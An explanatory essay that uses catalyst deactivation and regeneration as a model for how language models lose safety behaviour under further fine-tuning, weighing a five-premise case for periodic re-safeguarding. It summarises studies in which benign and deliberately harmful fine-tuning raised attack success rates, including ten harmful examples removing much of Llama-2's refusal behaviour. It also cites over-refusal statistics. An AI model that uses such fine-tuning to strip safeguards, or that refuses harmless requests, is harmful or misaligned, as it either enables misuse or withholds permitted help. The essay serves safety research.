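# Catalyst deactivation and regeneration as a model for the loss of safety training under further fine-tuning

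## The comparison and the argument built on it

Industrial catalysts lose activity in use, and many plants restore them by regular treatment. Language models seem to behave similarly, in that a model trained to refuse harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after someone trains it again for another purpose. If the two patterns are alike, the same remedy may work for models, and developers could accept that some loss will happen and repair the model at intervals. Neither field has adopted the comparison as a theory, and the argument depends on whether models lose safety behaviour in the way that catalysts lose activity.

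### Catalysts and reactors

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed by it. *Packed-Bed Reactor*, a set of course notes from Ankara University, explains that a catalyst typically works by lowering the energy barrier to the reaction or by opening a different route. With a solid catalyst, the reaction happens on the surface, at spots called active sites. Chemical Engineering's *Considerations for Solid Catalyst Loading* describes the packed bed, or fixed bed, as the most common type of reactor for solid catalysts. It is a cylinder full of catalyst pellets. Gas or liquid flows in at one end, reacts as it passes over the pellets, and leaves at the other end as product.

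Although the reaction does not consume the catalyst, the catalyst does not last. Argyle and Bartholomew (2015), in *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, a standard review, call the decay of all catalysts inevitable and put the cost of replacements and shutdowns at billions of dollars a year. They measure the decay by activity, the reaction rate at time t relative to the rate at the start:

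a(t) = r(t) / r(0)

A catalyst bed that converted 10 tonnes of feed an hour when fresh and now converts 8 tonnes an hour under the same conditions has an activity of 0.8. A catalyst can also lose selectivity, meaning that less of the converted feed becomes the wanted product. Engineers measure a catalyst's exposure to the feed as time on stream. Regeneration is any treatment that restores a used catalyst's activity, such as burning off coke, the carbon that builds up on the surface and in the pores.

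### Safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes an error E that says how far the output is from the desired output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η∇E(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇E for the slope of the error with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this step thousands of times or more.

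Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave within set limits. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) name two common methods in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison with a model's judgments, based on a written list of principles. Both methods change the model's weights and add no separate component to hold its refusals, although a company may put filters around the model.

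Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a software firm on its own code. These are cases of benign fine-tuning, meaning the data contain no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken the safeguards. The error in the equation above then measures performance on the notes or code. Unless the developer adds safety examples, it does not measure whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

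Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. Developers can store the correction separately or merge it into W.

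A checkpoint is a stored copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. A developer who keeps the checkpoint from before fine-tuning can reload it to recover exactly the earlier model, without the skill that fine-tuning added. Re-safeguarding means any treatment that restores a model's safety behaviour after fine-tuning has weakened it, such as further safety training.

### Two measures of safety behaviour

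Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. If a tester sends 240 harmful prompts and gets 24 harmful answers, the rate is 10 per cent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for the function that marks each answer as a success (1) or a failure (0). The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

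The word "attack" is slightly misleading because the definition also covers plain requests with no trick. In much of the literature, an attacker disguises the request or adds text to trick the model, and Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, accordingly define the rate over attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the plain request as the special case in which the attack leaves the prompt unaltered. That case matters most here because a model that has lost its safety behaviour may answer a harmful question asked plainly.

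A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*, it would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. A second measure is therefore needed for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Testers usually measure it with prompts that look harmful but are not. *XSTest* contains 250 of these, including questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to gut a fish. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so that a question about killing a Python process, for example, is set against one about killing a person. A model that refuses 30 of 200 harmless prompts has an over-refusal rate of 15 per cent.

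Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 models with openly available weights refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30 per cent of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the reverse profile, with 0.26 per cent refused and 29.71 per cent answered unsafely. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, at 40.70 and 11.70 per cent.

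Attack success rate alone is also not enough to compare methods of making a model safer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods that reach similar attack success rates. The original model refused 53 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. It refused 66 per cent after one method was applied and 99 per cent after the other.

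### What corresponds to what

With these terms in place, the comparison fits in a table.

| Packed-bed reactor | Language model |
|---|---|
| Catalyst | Model after safety training |
| Feed | Fine-tuning data |
| Time on stream | Amount of fine-tuning, in training steps or successive rounds |
| Activity | Safety behaviour, which attack success rate measures |
| Selectivity | Answering harmless requests while refusing harmful ones, which over-refusal measures |
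| Deposit, such as coke | Whatever fine-tuning adds to the model |
| Regeneration | Re-safeguarding |

The table lists fine-tuning data rather than users' questions because answering a question does not ordinarily change the weights. "Use" in this comparison therefore has to mean further training, and a model that serves a million people for a year without it has spent no time on stream.

The two scales also run in opposite directions, since activity falls from 1 as a catalyst decays, while attack success rate rises as a model loses its safety training. To put a model on the catalyst's scale, one can divide the share of harmful prompts that draw no harmful answer after fine-tuning by the same share before it. If the attack success rate rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, the model's "activity" is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. A plant manager might accept that loss of activity in a catalyst,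 but in the model it means five times as many harmful answers, which may be serious.

The deposit row is the weakest part of the table. An engineer can take a spent pellet out of the reactor and weigh the coke on it. The model's side of the row has only a placeholder, "whatever fine-tuning adds", with no indication of whether anything in the model behaves like a deposit.

### The argument in five premises

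The case for periodic repair runs as follows.

1. The loss of safety behaviour builds up gradually with use.
2. Something that fine-tuning adds causes the loss, and it can come off again.
3. Removing it restores the original state at tolerable cost, and does so repeatedly.
4. Measurement shows the present state of the model.
5. The rate of loss is predictable enough to schedule repairs.

Therefore, developers should repair a model's safeguards periodically.

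The argument is appealing because each premise has a counterpart in the plant. Argyle and Bartholomew write that catalyst activity usually falls slowly in a well-controlled process, although a bad operating condition can ruin a bed within hours. Gradual loss gives the operator time to act. In a model, gradual loss would mean that attack success rate rises slowly over many training steps or rounds of fine-tuning. If most of the damage came in the first few steps of the first round, there would be no long decline during which to repair the model.

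Premise 2 concerns the cause. In a more recent review, *Unlocking catalytic longevity*, Anekwe and Isa (2025) note that loss of activity through coke is frequently reversible, because the coke burns off in air or oxygen. The catalyst is still there underneath. The corresponding claim about a model is that its refusals survive beneath what fine-tuning has added, and that a developer can remove the addition. Alternatively, fine-tuning may alter the weights that produced the refusals. A developer would then have to rebuild the behaviour, which may be feasible but is a different operation from removing an addition.

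Repair can also do damage, because burning coke gives off heat, and Anekwe and Isa warn that the resulting hot spots can destroy the catalyst. A repaired model would have to pass several tests before anyone could say it was back to its original state. Its attack success rate should return to the old level without a rise in over-refusal. It should keep the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to add, since otherwise the developer could have just reloaded the old checkpoint. And the tenth repair should work about as well as the first, because the argument recommends repairing models routinely.

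A test covers a few hundred prompts, but a deployed model receives far more. Premise 4 therefore requires the count of harmful answers to be accurate and to reflect how the model would respond to requests outside the test.

The last premise is that repair can be scheduled. In refineries and chemical plants, the timing of regeneration depends on how fast coke forms. Where it forms quickly, continuous regeneration becomes an economic necessity, according to Anekwe and Isa. Suppose a model starts with an attack success rate of 2 per cent, each round of fine-tuning adds one percentage point, and the developer will tolerate 8 per cent. The developer can then plan a repair after every sixth round. Now suppose instead that the first five datasets add nothing and the sixth adds 30 points. A schedule based on the average of five points a round would call for needless repairs before the sixth dataset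 and would not prevent the damage it does.

The claim that repair is the right kind of remedy depends on premises 2 and 3, while the claim that it should be done at intervals depends mainly on premises 1 and 5. Premise 4 can partly substitute for premise 5, because a developer with a trustworthy test but no idea of the rate of loss could check after every round of fine-tuning and repair when the result is bad. This would still be maintenance, though not on a fixed schedule. A developer with neither a trustworthy test nor a predictable rate would not know when to repair, however well the repair worked.

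### A tool for judging the comparison

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1966, divided any analogy into three parts. The positive analogy is the features two things share, the negative analogy is the features they don't share, and the neutral analogy is the features whose status is not yet known. The terms "positive" and "negative" come from John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* illustrates the distinction with a wooden scale model of an airplane. The ratio of wing length to tail length is positive because it is the same in the model and the real aircraft. The wood is negative because real aircraft use other materials. People build models to learn about the neutral features, and as they learn more, they find out whether each one is positive or negative. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, fitted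 hydrogen well, but when physicists extended it to atoms with more than one electron, the features they had hoped would carry over proved negative.

Counting matches and mismatches does not work as a way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with gathering in groups.

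Hesse answered this by looking at causes within each system as well as similarities between them. Her two-column tables show similarities across the rows and causal relations down the columns. An argument from analogy is strong when the shared features help to cause the feature being inferred, and weak when the known differences tend to prevent it. She also required that the known differences include no essential property or causal relation of the first system. In the reactor, burning off the coke works because the coke was blocking the catalyst's active sites. The argument for periodic repair needs a similar causal relation between the problem and the remedy in the model.

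Suppose that attack success rate rose along the same mathematical curve that describes the decay of some catalyst. Hesse called this kind of likeness formal, meaning that two systems obey the same equation whatever they are made of, as electric current in a wire and fluid in a pipe do. A shared curve would help with scheduling, because a developer could use it to predict when the model will cross a limit. It would be little evidence of whether the loss resembles a removable deposit, since quite different causes can produce the same curve.

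The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hesse's demand for known causes as arguably too strict, because strong statistical regularities can also support an analogy. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton goes further and doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that an analogy is warranted by a fact about the two systems, which scientists have to establish case by case. The disagreement matters less here than it might, since both views require testing the five premises against evidence.

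Some features can be sorted without an experiment. A developer can copy a checkpoint for the price of storage, but a plant cannot copy its catalyst, so copying belongs to the negative analogy, the set of known differences. Whether this difference is essential depends on how often a developer can reload an old checkpoint instead of repairing the model, since reloading also discards the new skill. A removable deposit and a predictable rate of loss start out neutral, meaning it is not yet known whether the two cases share them.

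## How catalysts lose activity and how plants restore it

Regeneration works when a treatment can remove whatever made the catalyst lose activity. Coke can often be removed, but it is only one cause of deactivation. Argyle and Bartholomew list six mechanisms: poisoning, fouling, thermal damage such as sintering, loss of metal as vapour, reactions that turn the catalyst into an inactive compound, and crushing or wear. Poisoning, fouling and sintering matter most for the comparison with language models because they affect the active sites differently and so need different repairs.

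### Poisoning, fouling and sintering

Poisoning happens when a substance binds so strongly to active sites that the reactants can no longer use them. The best-studied case is hydrogen sulphide on nickel, which plants use to make methane from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The hydrogen sulphide molecule splits on the metal and leaves behind a sulphur atom, which covers several sites, changes the electronic structure of the nickel atoms around it, and can rearrange the surface. According to Argyle and Bartholomew, 15 to 100 parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide in the gas cut nickel's methane-making activity to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its original value.

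Fouling happens when material from the feed settles on the catalyst's surface and in its pores. In naphtha reforming, refineries pass a light petroleum fraction over platinum on alumina to raise its octane rating. Some hydrocarbon molecules join into rings, which grow, and the largest condense as coke. The coke covers some active sites and plugs the pores that lead to others. Its position can matter more than its quantity, since a little coke at the mouth of a narrow pore closes off the rest of the pore. Coke builds up only when it forms faster than hydrogen or steam in the reactor removes it. On nickel catalysts for making methane, a deactivating carbon film builds up only between about 330 and 430 °C.

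Sintering is a loss of active surface caused by heat, without any foreign substance. Metal atoms or whole particles move over the support, and small particles merge into larger ones. Only atoms at the surface take part in the reaction, so merging leaves less of the metal able to react. If eight equal spheres merge into one, the new sphere has twice the radius but half their combined surface. In one test at 750 °C, nickel on silica lost 70 per cent of its metal surface within 50 hours. Sintering is far slower in ammonia plants, where the iron catalyst typically lasts 10 to 15 years before it has sintered too much to be useful.

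Coke deposits foul a catalyst, though people often say that coke "poisons" it. The distinction matters for repair because poisoning, in which a substance forms a strong chemical bond with the active site itself, is often permanent. The two can overlap, since coke molecules can also bind to acid sites. In one of the zeolites (porous minerals that refineries use to break up heavy oil), this binding causes most of the activity loss when coke makes up less than about 2 per cent of the weight. At higher levels, blocked pores cause most of it.

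Fouling is usually the easiest of these losses to reverse. Whether poisoning can be reversed depends on the poison and the catalyst. Nitrogen compounds deactivate cracking catalysts, but the activity generally returns within hours or days once the nitrogen is gone from the feed. Sulphur, however, stays on most metals. Argyle and Bartholomew write that most poisons bind irreversibly, yet a summary table in the same review lists poisoning as "usually" reversible. Their detailed measurements support the first statement for sulphur on metals. Sintering is hard to reverse, although oxygen and chlorine at high temperature can break up large particles of platinum and some other metals.

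Premise 2 of the argument for periodic repair is that something added to the catalyst causes the loss and can be removed. This fits coke well but only half fits sulphur on nickel, because the sulphur is hard to remove. It does not fit sintering at all, because all the metal is still present and nothing has been added.

### How fast activity falls

Engineers usually describe the fall in activity a with a power law:

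−da/dt = k aⁿ

The constant k sets the speed and depends on temperature and feed. The exponent n, the order of the decay, sets the shape of the curve. For a catalyst that starts at a = 1, the solutions are:

- n = 0: a = 1 − kt
- n = 1: a = exp(−kt)
- n = 2: a = 1/(1 + kt)

With n = 0 the catalyst loses the same amount of activity every day, and with n = 1 it loses the same fraction of its remaining activity. With n = 2 it loses activity very quickly at first and then slowly.

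An exercise in CSJM University's *Chemical Reaction Engineering* (2021) shows how much the order matters. A packed bed holds one tonne of catalyst, converts substance A into substance R, and runs for 120 days between regenerations. The exercise offers three decay laws, with k equal to 0.0083 per day for n = 0, about 0.050 for n = 1 and 3.325 for n = 2. The rate of the main reaction is proportional to the square of the concentration of A. If activity is uniform along the bed, the conversion X, the share of A that reacts, works out as

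X = 100a / (1 + 100a)

where the number 100 combines the reaction's rate constant, the feed concentration and the amount of catalyst per unit of feed. The results are as follows, with activity first and conversion second.

| Order of decay | Day 10 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 0.92; 99% | 0.50; 98% | 0.0025; 20% |
| n = 1 | 0.61; 98% | 0.05; 83% | 0.0024; 20% |
| n = 2 | 0.03; 75% | 0.005; 33% | 0.0025; 20% |

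On day 120 all three catalysts are in practically the same state, so an engineer who tested them only then could not tell which law had applied. The right regeneration schedule is very different in each case. With n = 2 the activity falls to 0.23 after one day, and a regeneration on day 60 comes far too late to help. With n = 0 the conversion is still about 90 per cent on day 110 and then drops to 20 per cent in the last ten days.

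Conversion collapses late even though the catalyst has lost the same amount of activity every day. The fresh bed had much more activity than it needed, so losing half of it lowered conversion only from 99 to 98 per cent. A steady loss can therefore look like a sudden failure to someone who watches only the product. Likewise, a late jump in the success rate of attacks on a model would not by itself prove that the underlying change was sudden.

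How activity declines over time can depend on the cause, even for the same catalyst. Bartholomew and Argyle (2015), in *Advances in Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, describe a study of nickel on magnesia in which coke made activity fall exponentially, while a sulphur compound made it fall rapidly and linearly.

Under any of these laws, activity eventually reaches zero or comes arbitrarily close to it. Sintering often stops well short of that, because the particles approach a stable size. Engineers then use a generalised law with a residual activity a_eq:

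−da/dt = k(a − a_eq)ᵐ

Here m is 1 or 2. Argyle and Bartholomew write the law in terms of exposed metal surface area. Activity is proportional to this area in reactions whose rate per unit of surface does not depend on particle size.

Suppose two catalysts each initially lose 1 per cent of their activity a day. One follows the simple law with n = 1, while the other follows the generalised law with m = 1 and levels off at an activity of 0.40. On day 10 their activities are 0.905 and 0.908, a difference that few tests would detect. On day 300 they are 0.05 and 0.40. Early measurements may therefore be a poor guide to whether a loss will level off.

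Coke has a law of its own, which Alexis Voorhies published in 1945 from work on catalytic cracking:

C = A tⁿ

C is the coke content of the catalyst after time t, and A and n are constants that engineers fit to data. (This n is not the order of decay.) With n = 0.5, a common value, half of the coke present after 100 minutes formed in the first 25. The law predicts the amount of coke, so an engineer needs a second relation to calculate activity from it.

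These constants hold only under steady conditions, without bursts of impure feed or runaway temperatures. Even so, Bartholomew (2017) reports that a detailed model of deactivation saved one company millions. Premise 5, the predictable rate, is true of a good plant largely because its operators control the feed and temperature. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a different dataset each time does not have such steady conditions.

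### What the outlet of a packed bed shows

In a packed bed, a poison in the feed reaches the pellets at the inlet first. If it binds quickly, these pellets take up nearly all of it until they are full, and the poison then passes to the next layer. This creates a front that travels towards the outlet, with dead catalyst behind it and nearly fresh catalyst ahead. According to the notes to the University of Michigan's *Catalysis and Catalytic Reactors*, the front reaches the outlet at the breakthrough time, and its steepness depends on the reaction rate and the flow rate.

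If a bed is four metres long, the front advances one centimetre a day, and one metre of live catalyst is enough to complete the reaction, then half the bed is dead on day 200, but the product stays normal until about day 300. After that, less than a metre of live catalyst remains and the product deteriorates quickly.

Something similar happens in pre-reformers, reactors that turn heavier hydrocarbons into methane and hydrogen ahead of a hydrogen plant's main reformer. Their catalyst fails most often from poisoning, according to the trade magazine Refining India (2025), and the usual sign that its life is over is that heavier hydrocarbons start to appear at the outlet. Until then, the inlet pellets protect the rest by absorbing sulphur, and Refining India explains that catalyst that absorbs it quickly keeps the poison concentrated at the inlet.

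Operators can track the deactivation front by measuring temperature along the bed. The reaction absorbs or releases heat, so the temperature profile shows where it is happening. Digital Refining describes the Z90 plot, which tracks how that profile moves over time. Z90 is the depth at which 90 per cent of the temperature change has occurred. According to H2Tech (2022), plants use its trend to decide when to change the pre-reformer catalyst.

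The temperature profile also helps to identify why the catalyst has lost activity. PTQ (2023), another refining magazine, presents a model of a reactor that treats sulphur compounds. Without poisoning, almost all the heat still appears in the top quarter of the bed, even when the catalyst has fully aged. When contaminants deactivate the catalyst at the inlet, the heat appears further down. Both general ageing and inlet poisoning reduce activity, but only poisoning produces much of a moving front.

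A common operating practice makes the outlet less informative still. As the catalyst loses activity, the operator raises the temperature to keep the output constant. The reaction rate is proportional to a·exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. To hold the rate at its starting value, the operator needs

1/T = 1/T₀ + (R/E) ln a

With a starting temperature of 350 °C and an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, a catalyst that has lost half its activity needs about 373 °C to give its original output, and one that has lost three quarters needs about 398 °C. In both cases the loss would show in the temperature record but not in an analysis of the product. The run ends when the required temperature reaches the limit set by the equipment or the product.

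When an operator raises the temperature to compensate for lost activity, output holds up, but sintering speeds up exponentially, and the damage it does is hard to reverse.

Premise 4, that measurement shows the present state, is therefore true of plants that measure the right things, such as the temperature inside the bed or the temperature needed to keep output steady. It is much less true of plants that check only the product, and attack success rate is a similar check because it measures a model's output.

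### Burning off the coke

To regenerate a coked bed, the operator stops the feed and purges the reactor with nitrogen. Hot inert gas containing a little air then circulates over the catalyst, and the oxygen burns off the coke. After the burn, the operator replaces the inert gas with hydrogen and restarts the feed. Plants use oxygen because it is fast. Argyle and Bartholomew report that oxygen removes one kind of carbon film from a methane-making catalyst in 15 to 30 minutes at 300 °C, while hydrogen takes a few hours at 400 to 450 °C.

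Burning off the carbon can create hot spots, which can keep getting hotter because a higher temperature speeds up the burning. Operators therefore start with very little oxygen and add more as the carbon disappears. Too much heat can damage the catalysts used in hydrotreating, which removes sulphur and other impurities from fuel with hydrogen. These catalysts typically contain molybdenum with cobalt or nickel on alumina. At 500 to 600 °C the cobalt or nickel reacts with the alumina to form an inactive compound. At 700 °C molybdenum oxide turns to vapour, and at 815 °C the porous alumina changes into a dense form. Argyle and Bartholomew pass on a recommendation to stay below 450 °C.

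Even careful burning may not restore all of a catalyst's activity. The heat can cause sintering, in which metal particles merge, and metals deposited from the oil do not burn off. Some coke also hardens with time and temperature and becomes more difficult to remove, which is a reason not to wait too long before regenerating. Plants decide when to regenerate by weighing the output lost to reduced activity against the cost of stopping.

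PTQ's *Catalysis 2024 Issue* (2024) reports that, in a process run by the chemical company Evonik, burning alone restores around 65 to 85 per cent of a hydrotreating catalyst's original activity. A second, chemical treatment then spreads the clumped metals out again, which reportedly returns activity to its fresh level. *Rejuvenated catalysts optimise refinery margins in high severity ULSD applications* (Trotus, Adelbrecht and colleagues, 2022) also reports activity equivalent to fresh catalyst, but two of its four authors work for Evonik, which sells the treatment, so the result needs some caution. The paper also notes that a laboratory test must control every step with great care to detect differences of less than 10 per cent. A catalyst described as "equivalent to fresh" could therefore have lost a little activity. If it lost 5 per cent of its remaining activity at each regeneration, it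 would be at about 60 per cent after ten.

Naphtha reforming had this problem. *Fixed bed naphtha reformer catalyst regeneration*, by Norton, describes how refiners in the 1950s only burned off the coke. This worked, but activity, stability and yield dropped significantly each time, and after a few rounds it paid to replace the whole catalyst. Burning did not correct the size of the platinum particles or the amount of chloride in the alumina, which the reaction also needs. After some 30 years of research, refiners had procedures that burn the coke, correct the chloride, adjust the size of the metal particles and dry the catalyst without damaging its pores.

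With these procedures, Norton writes, a refinery can restore the catalyst to nearly its factory condition for many cycles. Refineries now replace catalysts almost only after contamination with substances such as lead or arsenic. Norton's employer sells advice on regeneration, but the history is plausible and fits the rest of the evidence. It supports premise 3, repeated restoration, on the condition that refiners not only remove the deposit but also learn what else has changed and repair it.

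Burning can also hide a poison instead of removing it. When plants treat sulphur-poisoned nickel with air, a layer of nickel oxide can form over the sulphur. Hydrogen must then turn the oxide back into metal before the catalyst can work, but this returns the sulphur to the surface, where it poisons the nickel again. Argyle and Bartholomew describe air treatment of such catalysts as largely unsuccessful. Very low oxygen pressures work better because the sulphur leaves as a gas before the oxide can cover it.

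### Stopping, switching and continuous regeneration

The lecture *Catalyst Deactivation* (Baerns, 2011) matches the type of reactor and regeneration to how fast the catalyst deactivates. The first two columns of this table show these matches, and the examples come from the other sources.

| Time to deactivate | Reactor and regeneration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Fixed bed, usually no regeneration | Ammonia synthesis |
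| Months | Fixed bed, regeneration while off-line | Naphtha reforming with shutdowns |
| Weeks | Fixed beds that swing in and out of service, or a moving bed | Cyclic or continuous naphtha reforming |
| Minutes to days | Fluidised bed or slurry, continuous regeneration | Cobalt slurry catalysts for making liquid fuels |
| Seconds | Riser, continuous regeneration | Fluid catalytic cracking |

Naphtha reforming has used several of these arrangements. Norton describes wartime units whose catalyst coked up after 20 to 40 minutes, so refiners needed two or three reactors to keep one running. From 1950, platinum catalysts extended the interval to between six months and a year. Penn State's *Catalytic Reforming Processes* gives 6 to 24 months for modern units that shut down to regenerate, though a list on the same page gives 3 months as the lower limit.

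Cyclic units, which date from 1960, have a spare reactor, so the operator can regenerate the catalyst in one reactor while the other three keep running. These units can go up to five years between scheduled shutdowns, but the design has not become popular. Since 1971 refiners have also been able to regenerate catalyst continuously. Penn State's *Continuous Catalyst Regeneration* explains that the catalyst trickles down through a stack of reactors, leaves at the bottom, passes through a regenerator and re-enters at the top. This keeps catalyst activity high but is expensive.

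Catalysts deactivate much more slowly in diesel hydrotreating. Trotus and colleagues put the usual life of a catalyst charge at two to four years, depending on how severe the conditions are. The refinery then replaces the charge, and a specialist company can regenerate the old catalyst elsewhere and sell it at about half the price of fresh catalyst.

Fluid catalytic cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, is at the other extreme. Argyle and Bartholomew list a typical catalyst life of 0.000002 years, or about one minute. The catalyst, a fine powder, travels up a vertical pipe (the riser) with the oil vapour and collects coke within seconds. It then flows into a regenerator, where air burns off the coke, and returns to the riser hot. The heat that can damage a packed bed is useful here because it drives the cracking reaction.

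This catalyst loses activity despite continuous regeneration, because steam and temperatures of 650 to 760 °C in the regenerator gradually destroy the zeolite, and nickel and vanadium from the oil build up on the particles. Operators therefore regularly withdraw some of the powder and add new catalyst. The circulating mixture of old and new particles is called equilibrium catalyst.

A simple balance shows how this works. Let s be the fraction of the powder that the operator replaces each day and k the fraction of activity that the rest permanently loses each day. Replacement adds s(1 − a) to the average activity and permanent decay subtracts ka. When the two are equal, the average activity is

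a = s / (s + k)

If the catalyst permanently loses 1 per cent of its activity a day and the operator replaces 1 per cent of the catalyst a day, the average activity settles at 0.5. To hold it at 0.8, the operator has to replace 4 per cent a day. If the plant only regenerates the catalyst and never replaces any (s = 0), the activity drifts down to zero, however well the plant burns off the coke.

### Guard beds

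Some damage is hard to repair, so plants try to keep its causes out of the reactor. A guard bed is an upstream vessel of cheaper material that traps poisons before they reach the main catalyst. The usual material for trapping sulphur is porous zinc oxide, which reacts with hydrogen sulphide to form solid zinc sulphide and water. Argyle and Bartholomew write that catalysts for making methane or liquid fuels from carbon monoxide and hydrogen need sulphur levels below 0.1 parts per million to last one to two years, and that plants typically achieve this with zinc oxide at about 200 °C.

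Refineries that treat the heaviest oil fractions use a guard bed to catch metals. An inexpensive molybdenum catalyst with low activity sits at the inlet and collects nickel and vanadium before they reach the expensive catalyst behind it. Other plants need to protect their catalysts from nitrogen compounds. In one process, 100 parts per billion of hydrogen cyanide and ammonia poisoned a cobalt catalyst within four days.

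A guard bed protects a catalyst only from what the bed can absorb, and only until it is full, so it needs its own replacement schedule. On a question-and-answer page of the American refining association AFPM, a supplier promoting a better absorbent describes a plant whose methane-making catalyst deactivated severely despite an ordinary zinc oxide bed upstream. The plant had to replace both the guard material and the catalyst frequently. A guard bed also can't prevent sintering or the coke that forms from the feed itself.

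## How much safety behaviour further fine-tuning removes

Premise 1, that the loss builds up gradually with use, depends on how much safety behaviour one round of fine-tuning removes and on whether the losses from successive rounds add up. Researchers have measured the loss from single rounds since 2023. The experiments below that run several rounds in a row all date from 2026.

### One round of fine-tuning

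*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known report that benign fine-tuning weakens safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct trains a model to answer questions about images. After one pass through a dataset (an epoch), they gave the model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5, a strict form of attack success rate.

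| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate rose in all five cases, but unevenly across types of request. Safety was consistently weaker for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2 and Mistral after a single round of fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labelling or code, so the effect is not limited to fine-tuning on general instructions.

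Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally removed more safety behaviour, but more epochs on the same data did not necessarily do so. They suggest that a model which has overfitted to its training data also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. If they are right, the attack success rate can fall because a model has become less capable, even if it is no more cautious.

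Deliberately harmful data removed safety behaviour much faster. Five epochs on ten harmful examples, in batches of ten, took only five training steps and raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent. A hundred examples raised it to 80.0 per cent. The nearest equivalent in a chemical plant is a burst of sulphur over a nickel catalyst, which deactivates it so quickly that the operator sees no gradual decline.

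### Five domains in turn

A company might adapt one model to medicine, then to law, then to code. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a sequence of this kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using LoRA with 5,000 examples and three epochs per domain, and repeated it with five random seeds. The paper mainly presents a method for protecting the model, but it includes unprotected runs for comparison.

They tracked a composite safety score, on which higher is better. The last column below shows what the score would have been if the model had kept 77% of its score in each round.

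| After fine-tuning on | Score | Points lost | Fraction kept | Score at a constant 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 91.4 | | | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 0.86 | 70.5 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 0.79 | 54.3 |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 0.71 | 41.9 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 0.75 | 32.3 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 0.76 | 24.9 |

Simple exponential decay (n = 1) requires the model to keep the same fraction of its safety score in each round of fine-tuning. The actual fraction falls from 0.86 to 0.71 and then rises slightly. After the medicine and law rounds, the measured score is more than seven points above the exponential curve. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the spread between seeds was only about two points. A constant loss of points (n = 0) fits no better. It predicts a loss of 13.3 points per round and a score of 51.5 after the code round, but the measured score was 43.6.

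Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the last two rounds to a floor, with Llama-2 still refusing about 20 per cent of harmful prompts however much it is fine-tuned. A sintering catalyst behaves similarly, as its activity levels off above zero. But if the score decayed exponentially towards 20, each round would keep the same fraction of the part of the score above 20. The fractions are 0.82, 0.71, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.39, which are further from constant than those calculated without a floor.

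These results don't rule out a decay law for models, because the domain changed in every round. The 17.9-point drop after fine-tuning on code may have happened because the data was code or because it was the third round. An engineer would have the same trouble fitting a decay curve to a catalyst if the feed changed at every measurement.

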